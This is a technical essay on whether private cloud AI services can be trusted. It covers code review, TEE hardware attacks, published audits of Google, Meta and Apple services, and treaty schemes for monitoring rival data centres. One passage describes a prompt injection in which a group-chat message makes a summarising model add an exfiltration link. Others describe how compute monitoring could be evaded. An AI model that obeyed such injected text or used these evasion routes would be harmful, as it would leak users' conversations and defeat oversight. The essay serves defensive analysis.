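A team of ten would need about 75 working days to read the 900,000-line Linux kernel tailored to a web server. If a new version appears every 20 working days, then by the time the team finishes, the service is running the third version after the one they read, so users never run reviewed code.

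The service could hold back each release until the review is complete, but this would also delay security fixes. A developer whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed pointed out another problem with urgent fixes. Outsiders need the new source code to reproduce the build, but publishing it quickly can show attackers the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

Reviewers can save time by reading only the difference between versions. If 2 per cent of the kernel's lines change in each release, the team of ten can read the 18,000 changed lines in a day and a half. Users then run reviewed code more than 90 per cent of the time, if the team has already checked the starting version in full.

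However, reading only the changes is less reliable than reading everything. A change can make old code dangerous, as happened in FFmpeg, so reviewers also have to understand the unchanged code. Missed flaws also accumulate. If there are again 0.5 bugs per 1,000 lines and one in ten breaks the policy, each update adds 0.9 relevant flaws on average, and a review that catches half of them leaves 0.45. After 13 releases, about a year's worth, the chance that the updates have left no relevant flaw is e^(−13 × 0.45), or 0.3 per cent. For an 851-line relay that changes at the same rate, the chance is about 99 per cent. The calculation ignores old flaws that the updates remove, but it shows that a small TCB is easier to keep checked, not just easier to check once.

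AEGIS also keeps the code that changes most often outside the TEE. The operator can change billing, logins or account management without affecting the measurement, so only changes to the trusted relay require a new audit. The biopsy service cannot keep its serving engine outside the TEE, because the engine has to handle the question, so it would need a sandbox like Continuum's.

Reviewers should check every version of a compiler. Wheeler describes an attacker who adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the backdoor survives in the compiled program, although comparing the source of versions 1 and 3 shows nothing suspicious. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the double-compiling test for every release. A malicious version of an ordinary program cannot infect its successor in this way, but while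 it runs it can copy every question it handles.

An operator could also go back to an old release with a known security hole, and its measurement would still match one that auditors had approved. The phone therefore has to stop accepting old measurements. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest publishing withdrawals in the transparency log and requiring up-to-date proof that a release is still acceptable.

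Most users won't rebuild each version themselves. Xie and colleagues let them accept any new measurement signed with a key they already trust. This makes updates easy, but it also allows whoever holds the key to approve a release that nobody has reviewed.

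## Hardware and firmware that outsiders cannot inspect

The phone relies on an attestation because a chip signed it. If the chip is faulty, or if someone else has its signing key, the phone may send the biopsy question to an attacker even if auditors have read all the source code and every rebuilt binary matches. P5 is the claim that the hardware beneath the checked software can be trusted. Outsiders can inspect very little of that hardware, so most of the evidence comes from reviews that the makers agreed to and from successful attacks.

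### What lies beneath the auditable software

An outsider who has a part's source code can read how it works. Someone with only the binary can detect changes to it and, with far more effort, reconstruct what it does. Someone with neither can only observe how the part behaves.

| Part of the biopsy server | Source code or design | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits of the processor and GPU | Closed | None, only the finished chip |
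| Processor microcode, which controls how the chip carries out instructions | Closed | Encrypted update files |
| Intel's TDX module | Public | Public, with Intel's signature |
| Main GPU firmware | Closed | Comes with NVIDIA's driver |
| Firmware of the GPU's security processors | Closed | Outsiders don't know how NVIDIA installs or updates all of it |
| Management controller | Depends on the server's maker | Depends on the server's maker |
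| Keys fused into the chips | Secret by design | None |

The management controller is a small separate computer that lets the operator administer the server remotely. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, an attacker can already use the controller to change the GPU's settings. The controller's firmware therefore doesn't need to be trustworthy, provided the GPU's own defences work.

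The fused keys can't be made public, so they can't be audited in the usual way. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. Anyone can check the certificate, but not whether somebody kept a copy of the key. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that whoever holds such a key, or can certify a new one, could sign a valid attestation for any measurement without having the chip. NCC Group, a security firm that has audited one of these services, also said that the hardware's maker must be trusted.

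Closed firmware also weakens P4. NVIDIA supplies the expected measurements for the GPU, and nobody outside the company can rebuild the firmware to check them.

### Working out what a closed GPU does

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, tried to work out how the H100 protects data, although its kernel driver was the only open part. They added code to the driver to record its messages to the GPU, and used NVIDIA's development kit to decode 1,588 types of command. CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running programs on GPUs, uses a public encryption library, so the team substituted a modified copy to see which keys CUDA used.

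Researchers studying the inside of the GPU had to rely on patents and public talks, which were not always consistent. In NVIDIA's patents, one security processor produces the attestation report, but in a talk at the company's conference, a different one does. The difference does not affect security, since users have to trust both processors, but it shows how little outsiders can establish about even the basic design.

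The team could test one defence directly. The host can normally access the GPU's control registers, which software uses to change the GPU's settings. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that hides most of them. The team read all 4.2 million positions in the register range, as a hostile host might. With the firewall on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA does not document these registers, so the team could not tell whether any of the 1,042 was dangerous. The zeros were ambiguous too, because a blocked register looks the same as an unused one.

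In their later study, Gu and colleagues classified the routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found several weaknesses:

- The driver encrypts its commands but not the information that organises them. A hostile host could track the commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some.
- Large memory transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so their timing could reveal their size.
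- When the GPU wipes memory for reuse, it reports completion through an unprotected signal that the host could alter.
- Some command queues were also unprotected, although signatures should stop the GPU from running altered commands.

The team reported these findings to NVIDIA and does not claim to have read any user's data. But it could not assess transfers through CUDA, the route that matters most for the biopsy question. CUDA moves the users' data, the model's weights and the programs that process them. Because CUDA is closed, the researchers could only reason about how it should protect all this, and they do not know whether it does.

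Large models create another exposure because they need several GPUs. On H100 servers, the links between GPUs carry unencrypted data for speed, even in NVIDIA's confidential mode for multiple GPUs. An operator who could tap those links might read or change the data. Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA to encrypt these links starting with Blackwell, the next generation.

### Outside reviews of TEE firmware

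Intel's TDX module is much easier to examine. Its source code is public, and expert teams from two large cloud companies have reviewed it with Intel's help.

Google Project Zero (2023), a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, reviewed version 1.0 of Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) with Google Cloud before its release. Their report, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), covers attacks from hostile hardware, startup firmware, hypervisors and other virtual machines. The reviewers confirmed 10 vulnerabilities.

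Microsoft then reviewed most of the code and specifications of version 1.5, finishing with a two-week session at Intel. It examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. According to Intel, three of these broke TDX's core guarantee of secrecy and integrity for virtual machines.

In 2025, Google spent five months reviewing two features of the same version, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. One was live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another host. Google reports that conventional code analysers found little and the team also used language models to look for flaws. The team reported five more vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses and suggestions, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities.

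The researchers say in CRN's *Intel* that the worst of the flaws would have let an operator defeat TDX completely. According to their report, which Kovacs quotes in SecurityWeek, a host could carry out the attack after attestation. The phone would have received a genuine attestation with the right measurement and sent the biopsy question. The operator could then have started a migration and read the virtual machine's decrypted memory.

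Later reviews therefore did find more. Biologists who remove fish from a lake, instead of marking them, can estimate the original number from how quickly the catch declines. If two equal efforts catch n₁ and then n₂, the estimate is

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If Intel had fixed Microsoft's six vulnerabilities before Google found its five, the estimate for version 1.5 would be 36 / 1 = 36, leaving 25 undiscovered. This estimate is very unreliable. The two teams did different amounts of work on different parts of the code, and the formula would have given no finite answer if Microsoft had found five vulnerabilities instead of six. But Google found nearly as many as Microsoft even though it concentrated on two features, so there is little sign that the flaws were running out.

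Google's February 2026 report, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, 2026), concludes that confidential computing needs repeated refinement and other defences around it. That August, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) listed several vulnerabilities in TDX firmware that could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. The reviews may already have found some of these flaws. Google had updated its own servers, but a phone that accepts attestations from other clouds also has to refuse old firmware versions.

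AMD's SEV-SNP has had similar trouble. Google reviewed its security processor in 2022, and Gu and colleagues cite seven further studies from 2024 and 2025 that found security flaws in SEV-SNP. The attacks used methods such as malicious interrupts and reading the processor's performance counters. Gloria Z argues that a long list of vulnerabilities doesn't prove an approach is fundamentally broken, because complex systems always have bugs and closed designs slow down the people looking for them. This is a good reason to continue the reviews, but it doesn't make P5 true of the chips that services use today.

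### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Firmware updates can fix many of these flaws, but they are less useful against an operator who can open the case. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used equipment connected between a processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others.

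Battering RAM gave access to protected memory on servers with Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. WireTap recovered an SGX attestation key. TEE.fail worked on a newer type of memory and recovered attestation keys from Intel machines. On AMD machines, it recovered signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the attestation key, which a separate security processor holds. TEE.fail also showed that a stolen processor key could be used to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation by making unprotected AI work appear to run inside a confidential machine.

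All three exploited predictable memory encryption. If a processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, an observer can learn from repetitions without the encryption key. To prevent this, the processor has to store and check a value that changes with each write. Intel gave up that protection when it extended SGX to large memories, and an update cannot restore it on existing chips.

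The theft of an attestation key is worse than the theft of one machine's contents, because the thief can run any program on an ordinary server and sign a statement that it is the approved program. That statement would pass every check AEGIS makes. The maker can revoke the key's certificate, but only after somebody notices the theft.

Intel and AMD responded that attacks of this kind are outside their threat models because they require physical access to the server. This is reasonable for a customer worried about network intruders or administrators who never enter the building, since neither can use the 2025 attacks. But under the biopsy user's policy, the attacker is the operator, who owns the building. Excluding physical access therefore leaves out one of the main threats under that policy.

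The exclusion is more convincing for the GPU. Its memory is in the same package as its processor, so there are no separate memory modules to connect equipment to. An attacker would have to open the package, which Gu and colleagues say is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA therefore does not encrypt the GPU's memory while it is in use. The GPU's packaging doesn't protect the biopsy question before it reaches the GPU, because the question first passes through the Intel processor's memory.

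### Partial remedies

**Open roots of trust.** A root of trust is the component that checks the first code a machine runs and anchors its identity. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for such components, and Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Auditors can read these designs, and their small size makes a proof more realistic. However, nobody can easily confirm that a factory made the chip as designed. An open root of trust can also start closed firmware, in which case it shows who signed the firmware but not whether it is safe.

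If roots of trust from two makers must both approve the same code, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25 per cent. Some H100 servers check the GPU's first firmware twice in this way, once with the GPU itself and once with a separate controller made by Microchip. Apple's service also has two roots of trust.

A second maker reduces the risk only if both makers protect the same thing. In the biopsy server, Intel's chip protects the virtual machine and NVIDIA's protects the GPU, so a failure in either can expose the question. With the same 5 per cent figure for each, the risk rises to nearly 10 per cent. Failures may also not be independent. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD machines because their memory encryption had a similar weakness.

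**Hardware inventories.** A phone that accepts any genuine chip is vulnerable to a stolen key from any chip in the world. If one in 100,000 of a million such chips has had its key stolen, ten stolen keys would work. If the phone accepts only the 5,000 chips on a service's public list, as with Apple's hardware ledger, the chance that even one of them has had its key stolen is about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that thefts are random, but an operator who wants to cheat can target a chip on the list, so somebody independent has to examine the machines and monitor them afterwards.

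**Physical security.** Locked cages and cameras make it harder for a dishonest employee to connect equipment to a server, but they do much less against the company that employs the guards. Anderson's guards were on the users' side, but guards who work for the suspected attacker are another part of the TCB. A customer could ask an outside firm to seal the racks or monitor the cameras, but would then have to trust that firm.

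### A state checking a rival's data centre

The hardest case is a treaty between rival states that limits AI development. Each side wants to know what the other's data centres are doing, but neither wants to reveal its models or its customers' data. The operator may be a government that can pressure chip makers and spend years attacking their products in secret.

Gloria Z argued for TEEs while she was a fellow on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though her view is not necessarily the institute's. She argues that companies already want private AI services, so their demand is funding much of the technology that inspectors need. An inspector could request an attestation just as the phone does. If the attested program applied safety filters and recorded how much computing each job used, the inspector would learn that the rules were in force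 without reading anyone's conversations.

She does not think today's hardware is good enough for this. A state could extract keys from it relatively easily, and two rivals are unlikely to accept chips whose makers are all in one country. She considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem and hopes that open designs will eventually reduce it.

Even a perfect TEE could leave some workloads unchecked, because an attestation covers one virtual machine and the host can start another. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that diverts 1 per cent of its capacity. Those 100 GPUs would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

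*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), another MIRI working paper, recommends giving up on processors that both rivals trust, at least for now. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its existing transistors, which adds no parts and is nearly impossible to detect. Cankaya also notes that three decades of research on nuclear arms control produced no mutually trusted electronics except extremely simple devices.

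His alternative is to have each state use its own processors and compare the results:

1. Passive splitters copy the light in the cables that enter and leave a group of AI servers. Simple devices called network taps compute hashes of this traffic.
2. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. The data centre keeps the traffic itself.
3. The inspector later chooses a random sample. The data centre has to supply the original data, which must match the hashes, to a closed facility on its own site.
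4. Computers from each state repeat the sampled work in that facility, and the two sides compare the results.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops the part that records the traffic. The data centre's owner also receives a copy of everything the inspector's devices send out, so it can recompute the hashes and would notice if a device were being used to smuggle out a model. Most of the parts that both sides have to trust are passive, such as the splitters, which contain no logic. Inspectors can take samples apart in a laboratory, and a complete check is far more plausible for an optical splitter than for a GPU.

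Checking a small sample can be enough. If a share p of the work breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for 3,000 checks and a share of 0.1 per cent. After 3,000 clean checks, the inspector can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the share is below 0.1 per cent, however large the data centre is. If the samples are weighted by the amount of computing, someone diverting 0.1 per cent of Gloria Z's data centre would need more than three years to reach the threshold.

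The repeated computation has to give exactly the same result as the original. Rounding makes this difficult because the result can depend on how the serving engine grouped the questions. Cankaya proposes that the data centre record the group sizes and avoid operations whose order varies. Otherwise, small unexplained differences could cause false alarms or be used to hide a message in the traffic.

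The design also has to stop data from leaving by routes without a tap, such as radio signals or power lines, and guards have to protect the taps from tampering. It is still a proposal, whereas companies already run TEEs on a large scale. Neither the design nor TEEs can find a data centre that a state has hidden, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* places undeclared computers outside its scope.

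The main disagreement is whether outsiders will ever be able to verify a finished chip. If they can, TEEs would let inspectors see inside the machine with much less extra equipment. For a treaty in the next few years, Cankaya has the stronger case, because university researchers have already extracted keys from current chips for less than $1,000 and a state could do far more. His approach is of little use to the person with the biopsy question, who cannot install a splitter in the data centre or bring a second computer to repeat the work, so that person still has to trust Intel and NVIDIA.

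## What audits of working private AI services covered

Google, Apple and Meta each run a cloud service that processes private data, and each company promises that it cannot read the data. Google and Meta hired security firms to examine their services, and the firms published how long they worked, what they found and what they did not examine. Apple publishes its server software and pays outsiders who find flaws in it. For each service, a customer would want to know what is in the trusted computing base (TCB), who has examined it, and whether an outsider could repeat the examination.

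### What each service asks its users to trust

A question sent to Google's Private AI Compute first reaches a frontend server. One group of servers then chooses where the model will run, and another checks the answer against Google's policies before the phone receives it. All these servers run in TEEs on AMD processors. The model runs on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs. Google describes its TPU platform as comparable to a typical TEE and says nobody can open a command line on it.

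The phone trusts this service differently from the phone in the biopsy example. According to NCC Group, which reviewed the service for Google, the phone has a built-in public key and sends data that only the matching private key can unlock. Keystore, an internal Google service, holds the private key and uses it for a frontend server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

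Google's own software determines whether the running code is the approved code. Borg Prime and Keystore belong in the user's trusted computing base, because anyone who controlled Borg Prime could approve a frontend server that copies every question.

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could get AI help with messages that Meta normally cannot read. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) lists three requirements. Nobody else may access the data, any attempt to weaken this protection must either stop the service or become publicly discoverable, and outside researchers must be able to verify both guarantees.

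The first feature summarises unread messages. When the user taps a button, the app sends the messages through a relay run by the network company Fastly to a confidential virtual machine called the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator passes them to a second virtual machine, where a language model writes the summary. A third virtual machine checks that the summary meets Meta's standards. The second and third use NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The app checks the Orchestrator's attestation, and the Orchestrator checks the attestations of the other two. The app accepts a measurement only if Cloudflare, another network company, has signed it.

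Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own servers and chips. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares several private AI services and proposes a new one, describes the 2024 design as similar to the iPhone's security model. A third-party relay hides the user's network address, the server deletes the data after answering, and Apple publishes the server software in a transparency log. But Apple both runs the service and certifies the hardware, so no independent company vouches for the machines.

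The 2026 extension to Google's cloud partly removes that objection. Apple still controls the software, but Google runs the machines, and the chips come from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host's software for this service so outsiders can inspect it.

Apple counts that host software in its TCB because it does not want to rely on confidential computing alone to stop side-channel attacks. The longer list may make the service safer, because a flaw in the host's software exposes nothing if the TEE works, and an attacker must still get into the host to use a leak in the TEE. Apple also keeps the service's attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine with no outside inputs, and frequently replaces the running copy of the inference software. An intruder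 who took over the serving engine would not find those keys there and would soon lose control of it.

### How long the auditors worked, and what they left out

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) says that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on Private AI Compute between April and September 2025, including time writing the public summary.

| Work on Private AI Compute | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 21 |
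| Cryptography of the connection between phone and server, and of the links between servers | 20 |
| Relay, transparency log, rules on outgoing connections, source code of the frontend server | 44 |
| Public summary | 15 |

Meta hired two firms to review WhatsApp Private Processing. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, report that six consultants from Trail of Bits worked for a total of 12 weeks in February 2025. They spent two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code, and later took five days to check Meta's fixes. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, report that NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing the same service in the first half of 2025.

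Counting a week as five days, the two firms spent about 175 person-days on Meta's service, compared with 85 spent on Google's, excluding work on the public summary. Even if the firms had only read code, at 150 lines an hour, they would have covered about 210,000 lines in that time, less than a quarter of the Linux kernel tailored to a web server.

The audits had to leave a lot out. For Google's service, NCC Group did not examine the confidential computing platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP, the phone apps that use the service, or the code of the encryption protocol that connects Google's servers to each other. It did check whether the servers used the protocol correctly. The review assumed much of P5 because it did not examine the AMD platform, which isolates the frontend server from its host.

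Both of Meta's auditors excluded Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's signing service and the work of AMD and NVIDIA. Hess and colleagues did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, attempt physical attacks, or comprehensively analyse the open-source software that runs the language model. Bakos Lang and colleagues excluded the code's many dependencies. The GPU driver and the inference stack handle users' messages unencrypted, yet they are among the parts the auditors examined least.

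Parts excluded from an audit may still have been examined elsewhere. Google had AMD's security processor reviewed in 2022, for example, and thousands of people work on Linux. But those reviews covered particular versions, so a customer would need to know whether the service runs the same ones.

### What "full coverage" meant

NCC Group says it reviewed everything in scope "with full coverage" in the largest stage of the Google review. But its detailed notes show that it could examine some of those parts only briefly or through Google's staff.

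When a program crashes, the computer can save the contents of its memory to a file for developers to study. On the biopsy server, that file could contain the question. Google had turned this feature off. The consultants wanted to confirm that but did not have permission to use the deployment system, so Google's staff shared a screen, crashed each of three programs, and showed that no such file appeared.

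The crash tool still displayed the programs' error messages. If a programmer had included part of a user's question in an error message, a developer could have read it. Google replied that its servers remove everything except fixed text from messages produced while handling user data, and that it has automated tests for this. It acknowledged that the removal code could have bugs.

NCC Group's consultants tested only three programs because, according to Google's documents, no others handle raw user data. The consultants could not feasibly confirm this, so they relied on Google's list of what to audit. If that list was incomplete, a missing program might never have received any scrutiny. This is the problem behind P1, and more time with the three programs would not have solved it.

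The review of outgoing connections had similar limits. The three programs could contact more than 370 other services inside Google. The consultants judged each service by its name and a description of the messages it accepts. Some links to these descriptions were broken, and others returned several candidates, so the consultants chose the most likely one. They found few obvious privacy problems but flagged some connections for Google to re-examine. Even a perfect list of permitted connections would stop only accidental leaks, because a malicious program could ignore the rules.

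"Full coverage" in this review thus meant that the consultants had looked at every item on the agreed list. That is weaker than reading every line, and much weaker than the complete check P3 requires. NCC Group is open about these limits, but a customer who read only the sentence about coverage would miss them.

### Flaws the auditors found

The review of Google's service produced 11 findings: three of medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory by sending it too much data. This could make the service unavailable but would not expose anyone's question. NCC Group describes the overall risk of these attacks as low in its summary but rates both flaws as medium in its table.

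The third medium finding is that an insider could sometimes work out who had asked a question. Before sending a question, a phone identifies itself to one server to get an anonymous token. It then uses the token to reach the model through a relay. An insider with the logs of both steps could compare the times. If only one person was using the service at that moment, the insider would know who had asked the question. The insider might also recognise someone who regularly uploads large documents. Google responded that such matches are difficult because so many people use the service at once. This is plausible for a busy service, but the protection is weaker at quiet times and for people with unusual habits.

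The consultants also noted a fragile function in the open-source library that secures the phone's connection. The function checks that each successful attestation belongs to the current connection. If no attestation has succeeded, the function has nothing to check and reports success. NCC Group did not count this as a finding because other code should prevent that situation, but a bug in that code could let the connection continue with no valid attestation.

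Meta's auditors found more serious problems, all before the service launched. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings: eight high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Several of the worst involved information the host gives to the confidential virtual machine. The measurement identifies the code inside the machine, but a hostile host can still send that code harmful inputs.

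For example, the host could compromise the virtual machine through environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and restricts the characters they may contain. The host also supplied the guest kernel with tables that describe the computer's hardware. These tables can contain small programs, so a malicious hypervisor could insert its own. Meta now includes a hash of the expected table in the measurement, and the virtual machine checks the supplied table against that hash at startup.

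Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability. This matters for P4 because the host can control what the approved code does even when a valid attestation describes that code exactly.

Another high-severity flaw was that the virtual machines running the language models did not verify the attestation of their own GPUs. Meta's design documents included this step, but the code did not yet implement it, so a review of the design alone would have missed the problem. Meta has since added the check.

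### How a server could identify an anonymous user

Other flaws would have let Meta single out one user's messages and send them to a machine it had compromised. Private Processing is supposed to prevent this by forcing anyone who wants one person's data to attack the whole service, which more people would be likely to notice.

One of these flaws was in the anonymous tokens. The tokens rely on an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. The server has a secret number k and publishes the point Y = kG, where G is a fixed point that everyone knows. Nobody can feasibly work out k from Y. A phone obtains a token in three steps:

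1. The phone picks a random string x and a random number r. It sends the server B = H(x) + rG, where H converts a string into a point.
2. The server returns S = kB.
3. The phone subtracts rY from S, which leaves T = kH(x).

The subtraction works because kB = kH(x) + rkG, and kG is Y. To use the token later, the phone anonymously sends x and a hash of x and T. The server calculates kH(x) itself and checks that the hash matches. It cannot connect this request to the first exchange, because the random number r disguised H(x) when the phone sent it.

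But the phone could not check the server's answer in step 2. A malicious server could return a random point to one chosen person and the correct point to everyone else. When that person later used the token, the hash would not match, which would identify the request. Hess and colleagues recommended that the server send a proof that it used the same k for S as for Y. The app now rejects a token without a valid proof.

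Meta could also have identified users through a simpler attack that needed no false answers. The app downloaded its encryption keys from Meta, which could have given each person a different public key and then used the key in each request to identify the sender. The app now gets the keys through Fastly, which is supposed to give everyone the same ones. This protects users as long as Fastly does not cooperate with Meta. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Fastly's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the arrangement ultimately relies on Fastly's fear for its reputation.

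### How many flaws both firms missed

heise online's *Writing Help*, a news article on Private Processing, adds the two firms' findings together to get 49 vulnerabilities. That overstates the number of separate problems, because some findings appear in both reports. Judging by their descriptions, at least six do. Both firms noticed, for instance, that the app would accept an old and possibly vulnerable version of a virtual machine indefinitely. NCC Group rated this a medium risk, while Trail of Bits called it informational.

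The two firms found 43 different problems, counting six findings as shared. The capture-recapture formula then estimates a total of 21 × 28 / 6 = 98, which would leave 55 undiscovered. If the firms actually shared ten findings, the estimate falls to about 59, with 20 undiscovered.

Neither number is reliable. The firms did not examine exactly the same parts, and Meta was repairing flaws while they worked. Both reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. But the firms probably missed the same difficult flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Many findings were minor recommendations about issues that would not break the policy. Still, if two expert teams had found nearly everything, their lists should have overlapped much more.

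Neither firm claims to have found every problem. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that no such review could be exhaustive, even with more time. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing on its servers or that it kept the data afterwards. Their finding is good evidence against an obvious leak but much weaker evidence against a subtle one.

### What remained unrepaired or changed later

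By the final review, Meta had resolved 16 of Trail of Bits' 28 findings, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. It had fixed 16 of NCC Group's 21 findings, accepted the risk of four and postponed one. Trail of Bits writes in its 2026 article that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the 2025 report lists two of the high-severity findings as only partly resolved.

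An attestation does not show that the server's AMD chip belongs to Meta, so a key stolen from any such chip could let an impostor join the service. Meta now publishes a hash of each approved chip's certificate in Cloudflare's log. This would make an unknown chip easier to notice, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the listed chips are in Meta's data centres or that nobody has tampered with them.

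In an August 2025 report, Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the logs identified each device. The Battering RAM attack followed that autumn, and a list of approved chips does not stop an insider from using it on a listed chip. Hess and colleagues had assumed that insiders might have physical access to the servers and recommended tamper-evident protection.

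The other partly resolved finding is that nobody outside Meta can rebuild the virtual machines from source code. Most of the deployments that Wilde and colleagues tested have the same problem. Meta has replaced some internal components with open-source ones, including vLLM, and says it is working towards reproducible builds.

The unresolved findings include several possible leaks. The length of the encrypted reply reveals roughly how long the summary is. A program that shares the processor's cache might learn something about a message while the server splits it into tokens. Meta considers the first leak a minor risk and says it will continue to work on both.

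The service has also changed since the audits. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* has a section on web search, which neither firm mentions in its description of what it reviewed. Bakos Lang and colleagues had argued that malicious text in a conversation could do little harm because the language model had no access to sensitive functions. In the worst case they described, someone who joined a group chat late could write a message that made the model add a link to the summary, and a user who clicked the link would send the earlier conversation to the attacker.

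Web search may give such a message a more direct route, because the service itself sends search queries outside. Meta's white paper describes safeguards for these queries, but the 2025 audits provide no evidence on whether they work. Customers who use web search therefore rely on code that those audit reports don't cover.

### What an outsider can repeat

An audit report shows what a few people saw at one time. An outsider who could repeat the work would not have to trust the auditors and could also check later versions.

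Google publishes the hashes of the programs its servers run, but the consultancy NCC Group says that only Google and auditors it allows into its internal systems can verify whether someone has compromised a component. NCC Group also found the process difficult for a newcomer and recommended a tool to automate it.

They also found weaknesses in the existing tools. One program for checking Google's approvals repeated whatever identifier a person typed in. An attacker could prepare an identifier that contained a false success message, and the program would display it as though the check had passed. Google says it has corrected this. In another step, auditors join three names with spaces and hash the result. If the names may contain spaces, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". NCC Group thought the practical effect was probably minimal.

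In November 2025, Google said that future versions would let experts inspect the attestations from both the phone and the server, and would open more code and binaries to inspection. It also promised further audits and rewards for people who find flaws. *OpenPcc*, whose survey relies on Google's 2025 documents, found neither binaries nor source code for the service.

NCC Group concludes that Google has strongly limited the risk from a malicious insider, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. For instance, Google could make Borg Prime approve a modified frontend server. The consultants call this power unavoidable, because a chipmaker can always add a way to extract data and the cryptographic alternatives are far too slow for AI models.

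By this argument, users must trust whoever makes the hardware, but it does not follow that the maker must also run the service and approve its software. Apple's service on Google's cloud divides these roles between several companies. For components that an attacker could use to extract data, Apple also requires two separate roots of trust from independent vendors. These arrangements would make a conspiracy harder to organise, although Apple's devices accept any software that Apple has approved.

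Meta gives outsiders more to inspect than Google does. Anyone who accepts its terms should be able to download the virtual machine images and the programs inside them. Only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can get the model files and the instructions given to the models. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta set a maximum delay between logging a new image and releasing it, because outsiders have only a hash until the release.

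The two firms describe Meta's log differently. Hess and colleagues call it a public append-only ledger, but Bakos Lang and colleagues say the version they reviewed did not appear to use the usual structure for one. Cloudflare signed and published each hash, and the app checked the signature. Without proof that an entry is in a single growing log, users must trust Cloudflare to publish everything it signs.

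Apple promises outsiders the most access. It says it will publish every binary for the service on Google's cloud, provide research tools, and let people in its bounty programme test live servers in a research mode. However, *OpenPcc* notes that much of the source code and the build process for the 2024 service is not public, so outsiders can examine the software but not rebuild it.

When Apple announced the extension in June 2026, it said the service would gradually reach its full set of protections during a summer preview. It planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year. Anyone who tested the service early in the preview may therefore have examined a weaker version than the final one.

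Publishing software also allows an audit but does not show that anyone has done one. Apple's announcement does not give the number of people who have studied the binaries or the time they spent, so the scrutiny of its service cannot be compared with the 175 person-days spent on Meta's. Outsiders have found at least one problem with the wider system. *OpenPcc* cites an attack by Zhou and colleagues (2026) that steals tokens from Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that uses Private Cloud Compute. The tokens are presumably the credentials that give a device access, not the word fragments that a model processes.

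### An open service on ordinary hardware

*OpenPcc* presents a prototype that other organisations could run themselves. The prototype uses commercially available hardware, an Intel processor with TDX and one NVIDIA H100, and serves an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vLLM. Its developers say that all the software inside the trust boundary is open source and reproducible, and that no other service they surveyed combines this with a complete working system.

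The prototype solves the problem of two attestations by sending both to Intel's verification service, which returns one signed statement about the processor and the GPU. As the AEGIS router does with its certificate, the prototype ties the server's encryption key to the statement, using a hash that the user's computer recalculates before sending anything:

h = SHA-512(random number, public key)

The gateway that directs traffic is outside the user's TCB. The TCB is much like the biopsy server's and includes a Linux guest kernel, NVIDIA's driver, vLLM and the machine-learning libraries. Its open code is easier to count and inspect than closed code, but the TCB is not small, and Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware and firmware remain closed.

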